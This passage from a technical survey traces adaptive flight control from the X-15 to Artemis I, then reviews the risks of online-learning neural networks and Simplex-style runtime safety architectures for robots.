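Rohrs and colleagues found that a small persistent disturbance, or a command at certain frequencies, could make the adaptive laws of the time keep raising the gain until the system became unstable. The Lyapunov proof still holds, but for a simpler model than the real aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini's warning that a real product may differ from its formal description applies especially to these controllers, because a high enough gain can turn that difference into instability.

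### Dead zones, leakage and projection

A dead zone stops the update whenever the tracking error is smaller than a threshold, so noise below the threshold causes no drift. However, the controller never corrects errors that small, and a threshold that suits an undamaged aircraft may be too large for a damaged one.

Leakage pulls the gain steadily back towards a default value:

dθ̂/dt = γ(ep − λθ̂)

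With λ = 1, the noise in the example above can push θ̂ no further than −1. But leakage also erases what the controller has learned. If the aircraft with negative roll damping flies straight through smooth air, its correction decays from −1.17 to −0.17 in a little over three minutes. At that point the aircraft becomes unstable again, and the controller must relearn the correction while the roll rate grows.

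Projection keeps the gain inside a set that engineers chose beforehand, such as −2 to 0. The Lyapunov argument still holds if the true θ lies in the set, and these limits would have kept the gain from reaching 17 in Rohrs's example. However, engineers have to know the range of possible damage in advance, and the controller could not fully compensate for damage with θ = −3. They also have to show that the aircraft stays stable while the gain changes within the set, as in the earlier anti-lock brake example.

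### The X-15 accident

The X-15 rocket plane made nearly 200 successful flights between 1959 and 1968. Only the third of the three aircraft had an adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96, which predates Lyapunov-based designs for aircraft. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky write in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that the MH-96 kept its gains as high as it could. It filtered its own output around 0.5 hertz, where its designers expected instability to appear, and compared the strength of the oscillation with a threshold. It lowered the gain when the oscillation exceeded the threshold and raised it again when the oscillation fell below. Pilots generally rated this aircraft as good as or better than the two with fixed gains, especially during re-entry.

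On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance slightly degraded the controls while Major Michael Adams was climbing. The aircraft drifted off its heading, reached 266,000 feet, and entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, in an inverted dive. The MH-96 then went into a limit cycle (a sustained oscillation), which prevented further recovery. The aircraft broke up at about 65,000 feet, and Adams died.

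The accident board concluded that Adams had lost control because he was distracted, misread his instruments and possibly had vertigo. Neither of its two main recommendations, a heading display for the ground controllers and medical screening for vertigo, concerned the adaptive controller.

Dydek and colleagues give the controller a larger role in the accident. They built a computer model of the aircraft and the MH-96, and represented the electrical disturbance as an 80 percent loss of effectiveness in one of the surfaces that control both pitch and roll. The model reproduced the drift in heading, the dive, the spin and the limit cycle. In their account, the fault changed the aircraft so much that the MH-96's available gains were inadequate. However, the 80 percent figure was an assumption, and the model could not reproduce Adams's recovery from the spin.

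They also designed a modern controller with a stability proof that accounts for limits on the control surfaces. It completed the manoeuvre in the same simulation, and they concluded that all 200 flights would have been safe with such a controller. The simulation does not establish this, because it included neither a pilot misreading his instruments nor any of the ways in which the real fault may have differed from the assumed one.

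Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, examined the whole aircraft using reconstructed flight data and their own simulation of the controller. They traced the loss to failures in the electrical power, flight controls and instruments, which affected the pilot's decisions as well as the aircraft's motion, and to oversights in the design of the displays. The controller contributed most clearly after Adams had got out of the spin, when the limit cycle removed whatever chance he had of pulling out of the dive.

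### Neural networks on the F-15

In 2006, NASA began flying a modified F-15 with a more ambitious controller. A conventional controller handled most of the control, and three small neural networks, one each for pitch, roll and yaw, added corrections. Each network multiplied its inputs by weights and summed the results, so the weights acted much like the adaptive gains above. The software could update them 80 times a second. The design used a dead zone, a form of leakage, and limits on the weights.

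The networks did well when engineers made the aircraft less stable in pitch. In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth reports tests in which the canards, small wings ahead of the main ones, moved so as to reduce stability by increasing amounts. In the table, the gain margin is how far the overall control gain could fall before the aircraft became unstable, and the phase margin is how much extra lag it could tolerate before becoming unstable.

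| Canard multiplier | Gain margin without adaptation | Gain margin with adaptation | Phase margin without adaptation | Phase margin with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 5.3 dB | 6.3 dB | 47.3° | 47.1° |
| −1.00 | 3.1 dB | 6.5 dB | 41.3° | 47.3° |
| −1.25 | 2.5 dB | 4.6 dB | 27.6° | 41.3° |
| −1.50 | 1.7 dB | 5.0 dB | 17.4° | 46.3° |

At the largest disturbance in the table, an 18 percent fall in gain would have made the aircraft unstable without adaptation, compared with 44 percent with adaptation. To calculate these margins, Bosworth had to treat the weights as constant, although they were not. When the pilot repeated one test manoeuvre, the weights kept changing and one reached its limit. The overall gain continued to rise, which reduced the margin at high frequencies and could eventually have excited vibrations in the aircraft's structure. Rohrs and colleagues had described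 failures that develop in this way.

The results were worse when the software froze the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control. A pitch command then produced half the expected pitching force and a strong roll. Two test pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and gave ratings on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* that adaptation generally improved the pitch response and in one case cut the unwanted roll by about 30 percent. But one pilot, who had rated fine tracking at 4 and 3 without adaptation, rated fine tracking in roll at 7 in two of his three tests with it. He had encountered a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response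 fall out of step and reinforce each other.

The other pilot's ratings show how hard it is to measure the benefit. On his first flight with the frozen surface and no adaptation, he gave a 6 and a 5. When he repeated the test later, still without adaptation, he gave two 3s. He had learned to fly the damaged aircraft, partly by unconsciously moving the stick diagonally, and this learning changed his ratings more than the neural networks did.

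Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced one of the roll oscillations to two weights. One had grown and was feeding roll measurements into the pitch controls. The other could have compensated if it had moved from −0.15 to −0.50, but the dead zone prevented that change. Engineers had set the dead zones at 120 percent of the errors seen in a simulated healthy aircraft, and the roll errors stayed below that threshold even during the oscillation.

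*Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, by Burken, Hanson and colleagues, reports a more basic flaw. One input to the networks was the conventional controller's own correction, which the software computed from the same error that drove the learning. The product of this input and the error almost always had the same sign, so the weight grew in one direction. A delay of 50 to 60 milliseconds between the networks and the flight computer kept producing errors that no weight could remove, which made the weight grow further. The design had a Lyapunov proof that its errors and weights would remain bounded, but a pilot may still be unable to fly through a bounded oscillation.

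The team changed the inputs, simplified the dead zones, slowed the learning and added a term that made the weights decay. Burken and colleagues report that the revised controller performed significantly better in flight than both the old one and the aircraft without adaptation when there were control-surface failures. Runtime adaptation worked here only after a round of lifecycle engineering, in which engineers diagnosed and repaired the adaptation rule on the ground between flights.

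### The F/A-18 flights

For its next experiments, on the F/A-18, NASA chose much simpler designs, partly because they would be easier to verify. Hanson and colleagues compared three, the simplest of which had essentially one adaptive gain in pitch and one in roll. In simulation, it sometimes adapted so far that the control surfaces reached their speed limits and the aircraft became unstable. The engineers so built a second version that slowed learning during large motions and damped changes in the gains. A third version also estimated outside disturbances in each axis.

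All three adaptive controllers reduced the tracking error after simulated losses of pitch or roll damping. With pitch damping reduced by 80 percent, one pilot worked so hard to control the unassisted aircraft that he lost too much speed to finish the task. He completed it with each of the adaptive controllers, and rated the initial approach to the target at 4. Ratings for fine tracking in this test improved little or not at all.

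The worst event occurred with the second version, which the engineers had modified to prevent excessive adaptation. The aircraft was flying in formation with a simulated loss of roll damping, and the adaptive gain had reached the right value. Then the wingtip vortex from the aircraft ahead began to push the trailing aircraft steadily to one side. The update rule multiplies the tracking error by the roll rate. Because the vortex added a constant offset to the error, every roll in one direction moved the gain the wrong way. The gain went to zero, which restored the simulated failure, and then to its earlier size with the opposite sign, which roughly doubled the loss of damping. A severe roll oscillation followed. A disturbance unrelated to damping violates the proof's assumptions, and the controller had responded to this one as if it were damage.

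Hanson and colleagues suggest filtering out steady errors before they reach the roll update, which had already worked for them in pitch. The simplest controller had gone unstable in simulation but showed no significant side effects in flight. This shows that the simulations were a poor guide to which version would cause trouble, though there were too few flights and pilots to conclude that the simplest controller is safer.

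A small tracking error did not guarantee that the aircraft was easy to fly either. In one test, the second version reduced the pitch error to about that of a healthy aircraft, but the pilot still rated it worse, at 5 compared with 2 for the healthy one. Pilots also complained that the adaptive controllers were unpredictable. The third version, though meant for emergencies, made the aircraft harder to fly even without a simulated failure. It changed the aircraft's response to the stick during abrupt manoeuvres, and the pilot who tested it rated the initial approach at 5.

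An adaptive controller that compensates successfully can also hide information from the pilot. *L1 Adaptive Control for Switching Reference Systems* (2021) describes test flights of another adaptive controller, which kept the feel of the stick constant as the aircraft slowed down. Pilots normally notice a loss of speed partly through a change in stick force. Without that cue, the test pilots spent more time looking at their instruments.

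The flights most strongly support using adaptation to respond quickly to a sudden change that the controller's structure allows it to cancel. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021) adds further support from a flight of NASA's Learn-to-Fly system, which updates its model of the aircraft during flight. After feedback had removed a small aircraft's stability in roll, the tracking errors were large at first, but the oscillations soon died down. A pilot found the same aircraft difficult to fly by radio control.

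The F-15 and F/A-18 experiments used software to create failures, but real damage might change many things at once. Hanson and colleagues tuned their controllers for a single speed and altitude, 240 knots at 25,000 feet, which left room to recover from a loss of control. Flight restrictions ruled out approaches and landings with the experimental software. The experiments did not test whether an adaptive controller could land a badly damaged aircraft safely.

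### An adaptive controller on a rocket for crews

NASA's Space Launch System, a rocket designed to carry astronauts, flew with an adaptive controller on the Artemis I mission on 16 November 2022. Hanson and colleagues say that adaptive systems "continue to challenge" traditional verification, and some engineers conclude that nobody could certify one. The Artemis I flight is evidence against the strongest form of that conclusion.

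VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues (2023), in *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control*, describe a controller with far less freedom than the F-15's networks. A conventional controller steers the rocket, using gains that engineers scheduled in advance. The adaptive part multiplies its commands by a number k, which in simplified form follows

(1/c)dk/dt = Kₑyₑ − Kₛyₛ − (k − 1)

where c, Kₑ and Kₛ are constants. The signal yₑ grows when the rocket departs from its reference model, and raises k. The signal yₛ grows when the steering commands contain fast oscillations, which may come from a bending structure or sloshing fuel, and lowers k. The last term is leakage towards 1, so that the rocket returns to its conventional controller once the trouble has passed. The oscillation detector takes its inspiration from the early adaptive controllers of the 1960s, including the X-15's. But the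 MH-96 always looked for the highest gain it could sustain, whereas this design changes the gain only when something seems to be wrong.

An early version limited k to between 0.5 and 2, and the version that flew also had fixed limits. The 0.5 to 2 range matches a common design guideline that a conventional controller should stay stable if its gain halves or doubles. Engineers could therefore check any constant value of k with familiar methods, but a changing k needed further analysis. VanZwieten and colleagues say that the usual frequency analysis and randomised simulations were not comprehensive enough for a changing k, and NASA separately assessed the controller's stability. The controller also flew more than 100 simulated ascents on an F/A-18 that imitated the rocket's slow response.

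The case for including the adaptive controller rested on past accidents. VanZwieten and colleagues list three rockets that were lost in the 1990s because of errors in the engineers' models and that this kind of controller might have saved. The earlier paper *Space Launch System Implementation of Adaptive Augmenting Control* also reports that the conventional design met all its stability criteria, but with little margin.

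NASA thus accepted an adaptive controller by making it a small, bounded addition to a controller that already worked. Approving one that may change many weights would be a much larger step, and NASA was approving its own rocket rather than satisfying an outside regulator. Artemis I carried no crew and stayed within the trajectory that engineers had predicted, so the flight tested whether the adaptive part would avoid interfering with a healthy rocket, but not whether it could correct a serious failure.

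## Neural networks that keep learning in operation

The adaptive controllers on the F/A-18 and the Space Launch System changed a few gains, and engineers knew what each gain did. A driving network may have more than a hundred million weights, and many of its behaviours depend on the same weights. Learning in operation could correct errors that adjusting gains cannot fix, such as misreading a foggy scene, but the side effects of each correction are much harder to predict.

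### A single weight update

An online update begins when an input arrives and the network produces an output. The software then forms a training signal, usually a number L, called the loss, that measures how wrong the output was. Finally, it moves each weight w a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

where η is the learning rate. The next input passes through the changed weights.

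Suppose the vehicle in the running example estimates the friction coefficient from camera images. A toy model computes μ̂ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is the paleness of the road and x₂ is its roughness. Both weights start at 0.2. Snow is pale and smooth (1, 0), so the estimate is 0.2, which is correct. Dry concrete is pale and rough (1, 1), so the estimate is 0.4, but the true value is 0.8. When the vehicle brakes on concrete, it measures the true value μ from the wheels and applies the update with loss L = ½(μ̂ − μ)² and learning rate η = 0.25.

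| | w₁ | w₂ | Estimate on concrete (true value 0.8) | Estimate on snow (true value 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| After one step | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| After many steps on concrete | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Every step reduced the error on the road the vehicle was using. But at 50 km/h, the final estimate implies a stopping distance of 25 metres on snow, when the vehicle needs 49.

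The model is large enough to fit both surfaces, since weights of 0.2 and 0.6 would be right for each, but examples of concrete alone don't determine which of the two weights to change. A step on input x changes the estimate for another input x′ by −η(μ̂ − μ)(x·x′), so the side effect depends on how much the inputs have in common. In a deep network it depends on the overlap between the two inputs' gradients, which nobody can judge by looking at the images. Mixing stored snow examples into the updates would move the weights towards 0.2 and 0.6, but someone has to choose which examples to store.

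### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

The damage to the snow estimate is a small case of catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data destroys performance on old data. Evidence from robots is mixed. *VANE* (2026) reports a controlled study of a robot model in which an online update that improved performance in one setting could worsen it in another. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026) let simulated walking robots adapt to steadily harder conditions, then returned them to flat ground. The robots immediately walked as well as they had originally. This was a mild test of forgetting because the learning rate was very low and every condition called for the same skill.

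A network can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. One cause involves the ReLU, a common type of artificial neuron that outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If training pushes that input below zero for every example, the neuron's gradient is also zero and its weights stop changing.

*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) showed that loss of plasticity, the ability to keep learning, could be severe over a sequence of thousands of image-classification tasks. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found it in DQN and Rainbow, two standard algorithms that learn by trial and error. Replacing the ReLUs with units that also pass on negative inputs reduced the problem, but new learning still interfered with old. Deep linear networks keep their ability to learn, according to *Plastic Learning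 with Deep Fourier Features* (2024), but they can represent only linear relationships. Restoring a vehicle's original network weights after every drive could avoid this slow decline, but the network would lose whatever it had learned.

### Wrong and missing labels

The friction example had a trustworthy label because grip was measured at the wheels, but no sensor reports that an unfamiliar object is a pickup being towed. Test-time adaptation methods, which update a trained model in operation from unlabelled inputs, therefore need a substitute signal. An update can improve the model's performance on that signal while making the system less safe.

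In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) adapted models that turn camera images directly into a planned path. One of their training signals was the distance between the position the model had predicted for the vehicle and the position the vehicle then reached. They added heavy noise to the images and trained one model, UniAD, on this signal alone, with safeguards against unstable updates. The model recovered 20 percent of the path accuracy it had lost to the noise, but its collision rate rose from 0.95 to 0.99 percent.

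The signal may be even weaker on the road. These tests used recorded drives, in which a competent driver determined where the vehicle went. When the model drives, the vehicle follows the model's plan, so even a bad plan would produce almost no error if the vehicle followed it accurately.

### Training on the model's own predictions

A more common substitute is the entropy of the model's predictions, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the model gives class i. Entropy is zero when the model gives one class a probability of 1, and highest when it gives every class the same probability. Fog and noise tend to raise it. Since confident predictions are usually more accurate, an update that lowers the entropy may restore some of the lost accuracy. The software generally changes only the parameters that rescale and shift signals inside the network.

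The weakness of entropy minimisation appears even with two classes. Let s be the model's score and p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) the probability it assigns to "normal". A step that reduces entropy changes s by ηsp(1 − p), where η > 0 is the step size. This change always has the same sign as s, so it strengthens whichever answer the model already favours, right or wrong.

Suppose ten tissue images share one adjustable offset, which the software adds to every score. Eight images score +1, for "normal", and two score −1, for "tumour". Each image initially pushes the offset equally towards its predicted class, so the offset rises. Once it passes 1, the model calls all ten images normal, and further updates only make it more confident. This would happen even if five of the ten patients had tumours.

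In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on breast-tissue images from one hospital, adapted it to images from others, and measured this failure, known as model collapse.

| Adapted to | Images with tumours | Predicted tumours before adaptation | Predicted tumours after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | 50.2% | 37.2% | 47.6% |
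| Hospital 5 | 50.4% | 15.0% | 0.0% |

At Hospital 5, differences in the images had already led the classifier to label most tumours as normal, and after adaptation it labelled the rest as normal too. Average accuracy can hide such a failure. Across all pairs of hospitals, entropy minimisation raised mean accuracy from 87.4 to 87.9 percent, even though accuracy fell to about 50 percent, no better than guessing, for a substantial fraction of the pairs.

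Nielen and colleagues corrected the problem by giving less weight to images in whichever class the model predicts most often. In the example above, the two tumour images together would then count as much as the eight normal ones, and the offset would not move. The reweighting prevented every collapse between hospitals and raised mean accuracy to 96.5 percent. However, about half the images from the two hospitals in the table contained tumours. In a screening clinic where one image in a hundred does, heavily skewed predictions would be correct, and the reweighting might do harm.

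*Adapt in the Wild* (2025) finds that entropy minimisation is prone to collapse when several kinds of shift occur at once, when inputs come in small batches, and when the mixture of classes is uneven or changing. Road vehicles may encounter all three conditions. Rain can come with darkness, images arrive as a stream, and an hour on a freeway may include no pedestrians. In tests by Nielen and colleagues on corrupted photographs, a method called ROID raised one classifier's accuracy from 31.4 to 46.8 percent when images arrived in batches of 64. When images arrived one at a time, accuracy fell to 0.1 percent, no better than guessing among the 1,000 categories.

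### Results in driving and robotics

The full method of Fang and colleagues combines entropy with the position signal. As safeguards, it keeps each adjustable parameter within 0.005 of a running average of its recent values and undoes any update that fails to reduce the position error. Each update changes about 0.01 percent of the model's parameters and takes about 20 milliseconds.

Across six driving models, this reversed an average of 30 percent of the increase in collision rate caused by heavy image noise. UniAD's rate was 0.29 percent on clean images, 0.95 percent with noise, and 0.72 percent with noise and adaptation, which is still about two and a half times the rate on clean images. Without the step that undoes bad updates, the rate was 0.96 percent, slightly worse than with no adaptation. With simulated snow, adaptation reversed an average of 20 percent of the increase. The snow altered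 only the images, so the test did not cover slippery roads.

The safeguards do not limit the total change. The running average can move by up to 0.001 per frame, so a parameter could move by as much as 1 over 1,000 frames. The software restored the original parameters after each short recorded scene, so the main results are weak evidence of how the method would perform over a full day of driving. In one simulation where the model did control the vehicle, the adapted version avoided a sideswipe that the original had not, but this was a single case.

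Alfarra and colleagues tested adaptation on a real four-legged robot. They attached weights to its two left legs, and the robot's onboard computer then updated the walking policy for four minutes. The training signal came from a "critic", a network that had learned during the original training to estimate how well a movement would turn out. In three-second trials, the robot's average score for following a commanded velocity rose from 89.8 to 98.7 out of a possible 150. The trials did not test safety directly.

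Maximising the critic's estimate can be unstable in severe conditions, because the policy may settle on movements that the critic overrates. Alfarra and colleagues therefore favoured movements for which the critic's prediction had higher entropy, the reverse of the approach used for image classifiers. They also found ordinary entropy minimisation ineffective for walking robots. The original policies in the simulations had trained only on flat ground under constant conditions, and policies with more varied training might have gained less from adaptation.

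Offline adaptation may provide some of the benefit of learning during operation. *Juno* (2026) describes a robot arm that made 40 attempts in each new condition, after which its developers adapted the model offline and froze it again. Its success rate rose from 40 to 65 percent with noisy observations and from 55 to 70 percent under changing light. Engineers could test the adapted model before using it. The delay would be acceptable for a new warehouse, but offline adaptation would be too slow to help with a sudden patch of ice.

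### Poisoned inputs and unsafe exploration

A doctored road sign can mislead a fixed model with no memory only while the sign is in view, but if a model learns from the sign, the effect can persist in its weights and change how it responds to ordinary signs. An attacker can exploit the overlap that caused the accidental damage in the friction example by choosing inputs whose updates also change the model's responses to other inputs.

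In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier work may have overstated the danger by giving attackers unrealistic advantages, such as full knowledge of the model or access to other users' inputs. Under more realistic assumptions, they found adaptation methods more robust than previously believed. The risk remains, however, because they also designed an effective attack that needs no access to ordinary inputs.

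*On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes updating a robot's policy during a task with reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by rewarding successful actions. Reinforcement learning can cause harm even without an attacker, because the learner discovers what an untried action does by taking it. A vehicle that used trial and error to find the highest safe speed on a snowy bend would sometimes have to exceed that speed. Choosing actions cautiously reduces the danger but slows the learning. By the 3/n bound, even 3,000 harmless trials of an action would show only that it probably fails less than once in 1,000 attempts.

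The National Academies committee notes that collecting such data safely may require special test ranges or accurate simulators. Robots can also learn by trial and error where mistakes do little harm. In *VLRLA*, Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026) told a robot to put a power adapter on a plate, without specifying which of two plates would earn the reward. The robot's success rate rose once it had feedback from a first attempt, and a wrong guess did no damage.

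### Monitoring, retraining and recertifying

A US Navy laboratory designed an architecture to catch several of these failures. Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues (2023), in *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems*, wanted cameras on aircraft carriers to track activity on deck as conditions changed. Their design works as follows:

- Several small networks classify each image, and a manager combines their answers according to measures of trust, such as each network's confidence and the image's similarity to its training data.
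- A monitor compares performance with the requirements and checks a stored test set for signs of forgetting. It can alert a person, start retraining or shut the system down.
- Retraining changes a spare set of weights. These replace the working set only if they meet the safety and performance standards and the working set has failed them or, optionally, performs worse. The operator can also require human approval.
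- A predictor generates the data that the system is likely to meet next, and a certifier uses them to estimate how long the system will continue to meet its requirements.

With human approval switched on, this resembles a fast form of lifecycle engineering. With it switched off, the system approves its own updates.

Goodman and colleagues tested parts of the design on small images of rotated digits. A single network trained on digits rotated by 0 to 10 degrees classified those rotated by 10 to 20 degrees perfectly, but its accuracy was only 22 percent at 90 to 120 degrees. Retraining made no significant difference when the rotation changed quickly, but it helped in a second experiment with slower change, where the system remained usable well beyond its original range. The rotation rates given for the two experiments overlap, so speed may not explain the whole difference. Each result was an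 average of only three runs.

A more basic difficulty is that the system cannot measure its accuracy on live images without labels, so the monitor relied on confidence and similar measures. These correlated with accuracy in the digit tests, but Nielen and colleagues' results show how confidence and accuracy can diverge, since a collapsed classifier may be highly confident while missing every tumour. The Navy design also adds confidently classified images to its own training data, which could reinforce such errors. A stored test set would reveal damage to old skills, but not whether the system handles a new condition correctly.

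The experiments support retraining under some kinds of gradual change. They did not test the predictor or the certifier, so they provide no evidence that a deployed system can recertify itself.

### Fixed weights with a changing memory

A robot can also adapt without changing any weights. Many new robots use a vision-language-action model, a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. If the network also receives a record of earlier attempts, the same image and instruction can lead to different movements as the record changes.

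Suppose the weights in the friction example stay at 0.2, but the software stores its latest error and adds it to the next estimate. After the vehicle brakes on concrete, the stored correction is +0.4. On the first patch of snow, the software then estimates friction at 0.6 instead of 0.2, which implies a stopping distance of 16 metres instead of 49. Braking on one surface has made the estimate worse on another, even though the weights have not changed. Clearing the stored correction would restore the original behaviour.

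Shi and colleagues built a robot that keeps a compressed history of its observations, actions and rewards, while its weights remain fixed. When it had to pick up a starfruit and put it in a bowl or on a plate, its success rate rose from 26.7 percent on the first attempt to 66.7 percent on the fourth. These figures come from only 15 runs, and the same model without the memory module succeeded 40 percent of the time. The results for grapes did not improve steadily.

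Simulations showed more clearly how much the memory matters. When Shi and colleagues erased the history, success on two tasks stayed near zero. When they loaded a history from an earlier run into a new one, initial success rose from about 55 to 70 percent on one task and from 65 to 85 percent on the other. A changing memory can alter performance as much as retraining does. Over 12 simulated tasks, the original model succeeded 50.9 percent of the time, compared with 60.0 percent after reinforcement learning changed its weights and 63.4 percent with memory.

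*Zeva-Ego* (2026) argues that weight updates during deployment can be slow and unstable, so it keeps the policy fixed and gives it records of what its earlier actions achieved. *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment* (2026) uses a robot's recent movements to compensate for hardware faults such as a misaligned joint sensor. *Retrieve-then-Steer* (2026) stores successful sequences of actions and retrieves them to guide later ones. Retrieval can prevent a robot from applying a correction meant for concrete when it is on snow, provided that the software recognises the two situations as different. The memory can also be wrong, for instance if the robot records a lucky success as a good method.

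The settings that control the memory may also change. *Robota-Embed* (2026) describes a robot that uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a fixed policy. Repeated attempts add to the robot's memory, and feedback adjusts what the software retrieves and how much history it keeps. All these robots count as adapting at runtime, even though their networks' weights do not change.

A software version number therefore does not fully identify such a robot. To reproduce a failure, engineers also need the contents of the robot's memory at the time of the failure. Tests that start with an empty memory cover only one of its possible states. Some designs store memory in the network's weights. The robot in *T2Mem* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) stores what it has seen in "fast weights", a part of the network that it retrains during a task.

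## Keeping runtime adaptation inside verified limits

Engineers cannot test every set of weights or every memory that a learning robot might acquire in service, but they can put a check between the learned controller and the motors that switches to a simpler controller when the learned one outputs a dangerous command. This check limits only what the robot does and leaves the weights free to change, whereas projection, in the flight controllers described earlier, limits the gains themselves.

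### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the best-known design of this kind, the Simplex architecture. An unverified "advanced" controller normally runs the machine because it performs well. A verified backup performs less well but keeps the machine safe. At each control step, a decision module chooses between them:

1. The advanced controller proposes an action.
2. The decision module works out where that action would take the machine by the next step.
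3. If the backup could still keep the machine safe from there, the machine carries out the action.
4. Otherwise the backup takes over at once, and the proposed action never happens.

The states from which the backup can guarantee safety make up the recoverable set, R. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define it by two properties. R contains no unsafe state, and the backup never leaves it:

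if s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is in R

where s is the machine's state, β(s) is the backup's action in that state, and f(s, a) is the state that follows action a.

If the machine starts in R, it never reaches an unsafe state, because the decision module allows only actions that keep it in R and the backup's actions also keep it there. This argument doesn't depend on the advanced controller's weights, so updating them can't invalidate it. The weights still affect performance, because a badly trained controller may trigger the backup so often that the machine never finishes its task.

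Phan and colleagues' simulated rover shows how the check works. It has a top speed of 0.8 m/s and can brake at 1.6 m/s², so it needs v²/2a = 0.2 metres to stop from top speed. It must also stay 0.2 metres from any obstacle, and the engineers add 0.01 metres for blind spots between its sensors. At top speed, its state is therefore recoverable if the nearest obstacle is at least 0.41 metres away.

Suppose the rover is heading straight for an obstacle 0.45 metres away. It is still in the recoverable set, but another control step of 0.1 seconds at top speed would bring it to 0.37 metres from the obstacle. The decision module rejects that step, and the rover brakes to a stop 0.25 metres away. If the module had allowed that step, the rover would have stopped at 0.17 metres, inside the margin.

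### Retraining after a takeover

In early Simplex designs, a controller that proposed an unrecoverable action stayed disabled until someone switched it back on. That is reasonable for a fixed model, which would probably make the same mistake again. Phan and colleagues retrain the controller while it is disabled.

While the backup drives, the neural network runs in shadow mode. At each step the software computes what the network would have done, adds some random variation, and simulates the result one step ahead. The network receives a reward for reaching the target and a penalty of 20,000 points for an unrecoverable action, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm updates its weights. The network can therefore learn from dangerous actions that the rover never takes. It regains control once the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The backup might take over again at 0.41 metres, and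 the gap between the two distances stops the controllers from repeatedly alternating.

The rover had to reach a target in a field of 12 obstacles. The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which gave the network about 71,000 updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the backup from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Result of the run | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
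| Proposed an unrecoverable action | 100 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |

These 71,000 retraining updates helped more than another three million steps of ordinary training, perhaps because they concentrated on places where the network had failed. Eight unrecoverable actions in 1,000 runs would still be far too many for a rover with no backup. The obstacles also stayed in the same places throughout, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the course.

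A separate experiment, on balancing a simulated pendulum, compared two ways of learning from a rejected action. When the software replaced the network's action with the backup's and trained on the replacement, all 1,000 test runs ended in an unrecoverable action. When it kept the rejected action as a training example and penalised it, none of the test runs did. The result was the same with two learning algorithms. A network trained only on safe actions apparently has little chance to learn which actions to avoid.

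### A teacher that updates its model

Neural Simplex changes the network but not the backup. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Runtime Learning Machine* that a backup designed around a fixed model becomes unreliable when conditions change the machine's behaviour too much. For example, a walking robot's backup may be designed for more grip than an icy floor provides.

Their design pairs a learning controller, the "student", with a verified "teacher" that recalculates its own model. The engineers first set hard limits on the machine's state, such as a range of speeds. Inside those limits they define a smaller safety envelope,

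sᵀPs ≤ 1

which is an ellipse when the state s has two variables, with the matrix P fixing its shape. The student controls the machine inside the envelope. When the state crosses the edge, the teacher takes over for a set number of steps. It builds a linear model of the machine from the current sensor readings, then computes a controller that steers the state back towards a point inside the envelope. The calculation takes 0.01 to 0.04 seconds. The software also stores the teacher's actions as training examples for the student.

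This check acts after the machine has crossed the envelope, so it depends on the space between the envelope and the hard limits. The safety proof assumes that the state at takeover lies exactly on the envelope's edge, so it doesn't cover a sudden shove that carries the machine well past the edge in one step.

Cao and colleagues first tested the design on a simulated cart that balances a pole, with friction outside the training range and random disturbances to the cart's commands. In the first episode, the design kept the cart and pole within their limits from two starting positions, while versions with a fixed-model backup did not. The student also learned from the teacher. When the teacher was switched off after a few episodes, the student stayed within the hard limits from ten random starting positions, and by episode 20 it stayed inside the tighter envelope.

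The researchers then used a real four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, which had trained in simulation to walk at 0.6 m/s. It now had to walk at 0.35 m/s, keeping its speed within 0.3 m/s and its height within 0.15 m of the commanded values. It learned over 20 episodes of 15 seconds each. In other trials, it stayed within its limits while people kicked it, pushed it sideways or dropped a load of about 1.8 kg on its back. In simulation, a different robot, the Go2, walked onto uneven, icy terrain using a controller trained for the A1 on flat ground.

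The evidence for the robots consists mainly of plots and videos, without counts of failures over many trials. The 20 learning episodes total five minutes. Even if the robot never broke a limit in that time, the 3/n bound would allow up to 36 failures an hour.

The two studies also had different results in training. Cao and colleagues found that the student learned faster and more steadily when the software replaced the student's unsafe actions with the teacher's, which is close to the method that failed on Phan and colleagues' pendulum. The reward may explain the difference. Cao and colleagues' student gets a higher reward whenever the state moves towards the centre of the envelope, so it can learn something about which direction is dangerous even from a safe example.

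According to Cao and colleagues, the teacher tolerates "unknown unknowns", meaning events that nobody could have predicted. Their theorem covers these events only if the sensors, computer and mechanical parts work, and the error in the teacher's model stays within a bound that the engineers chose beforehand. If that bound is too large, the equations for the teacher's controller have no solution.

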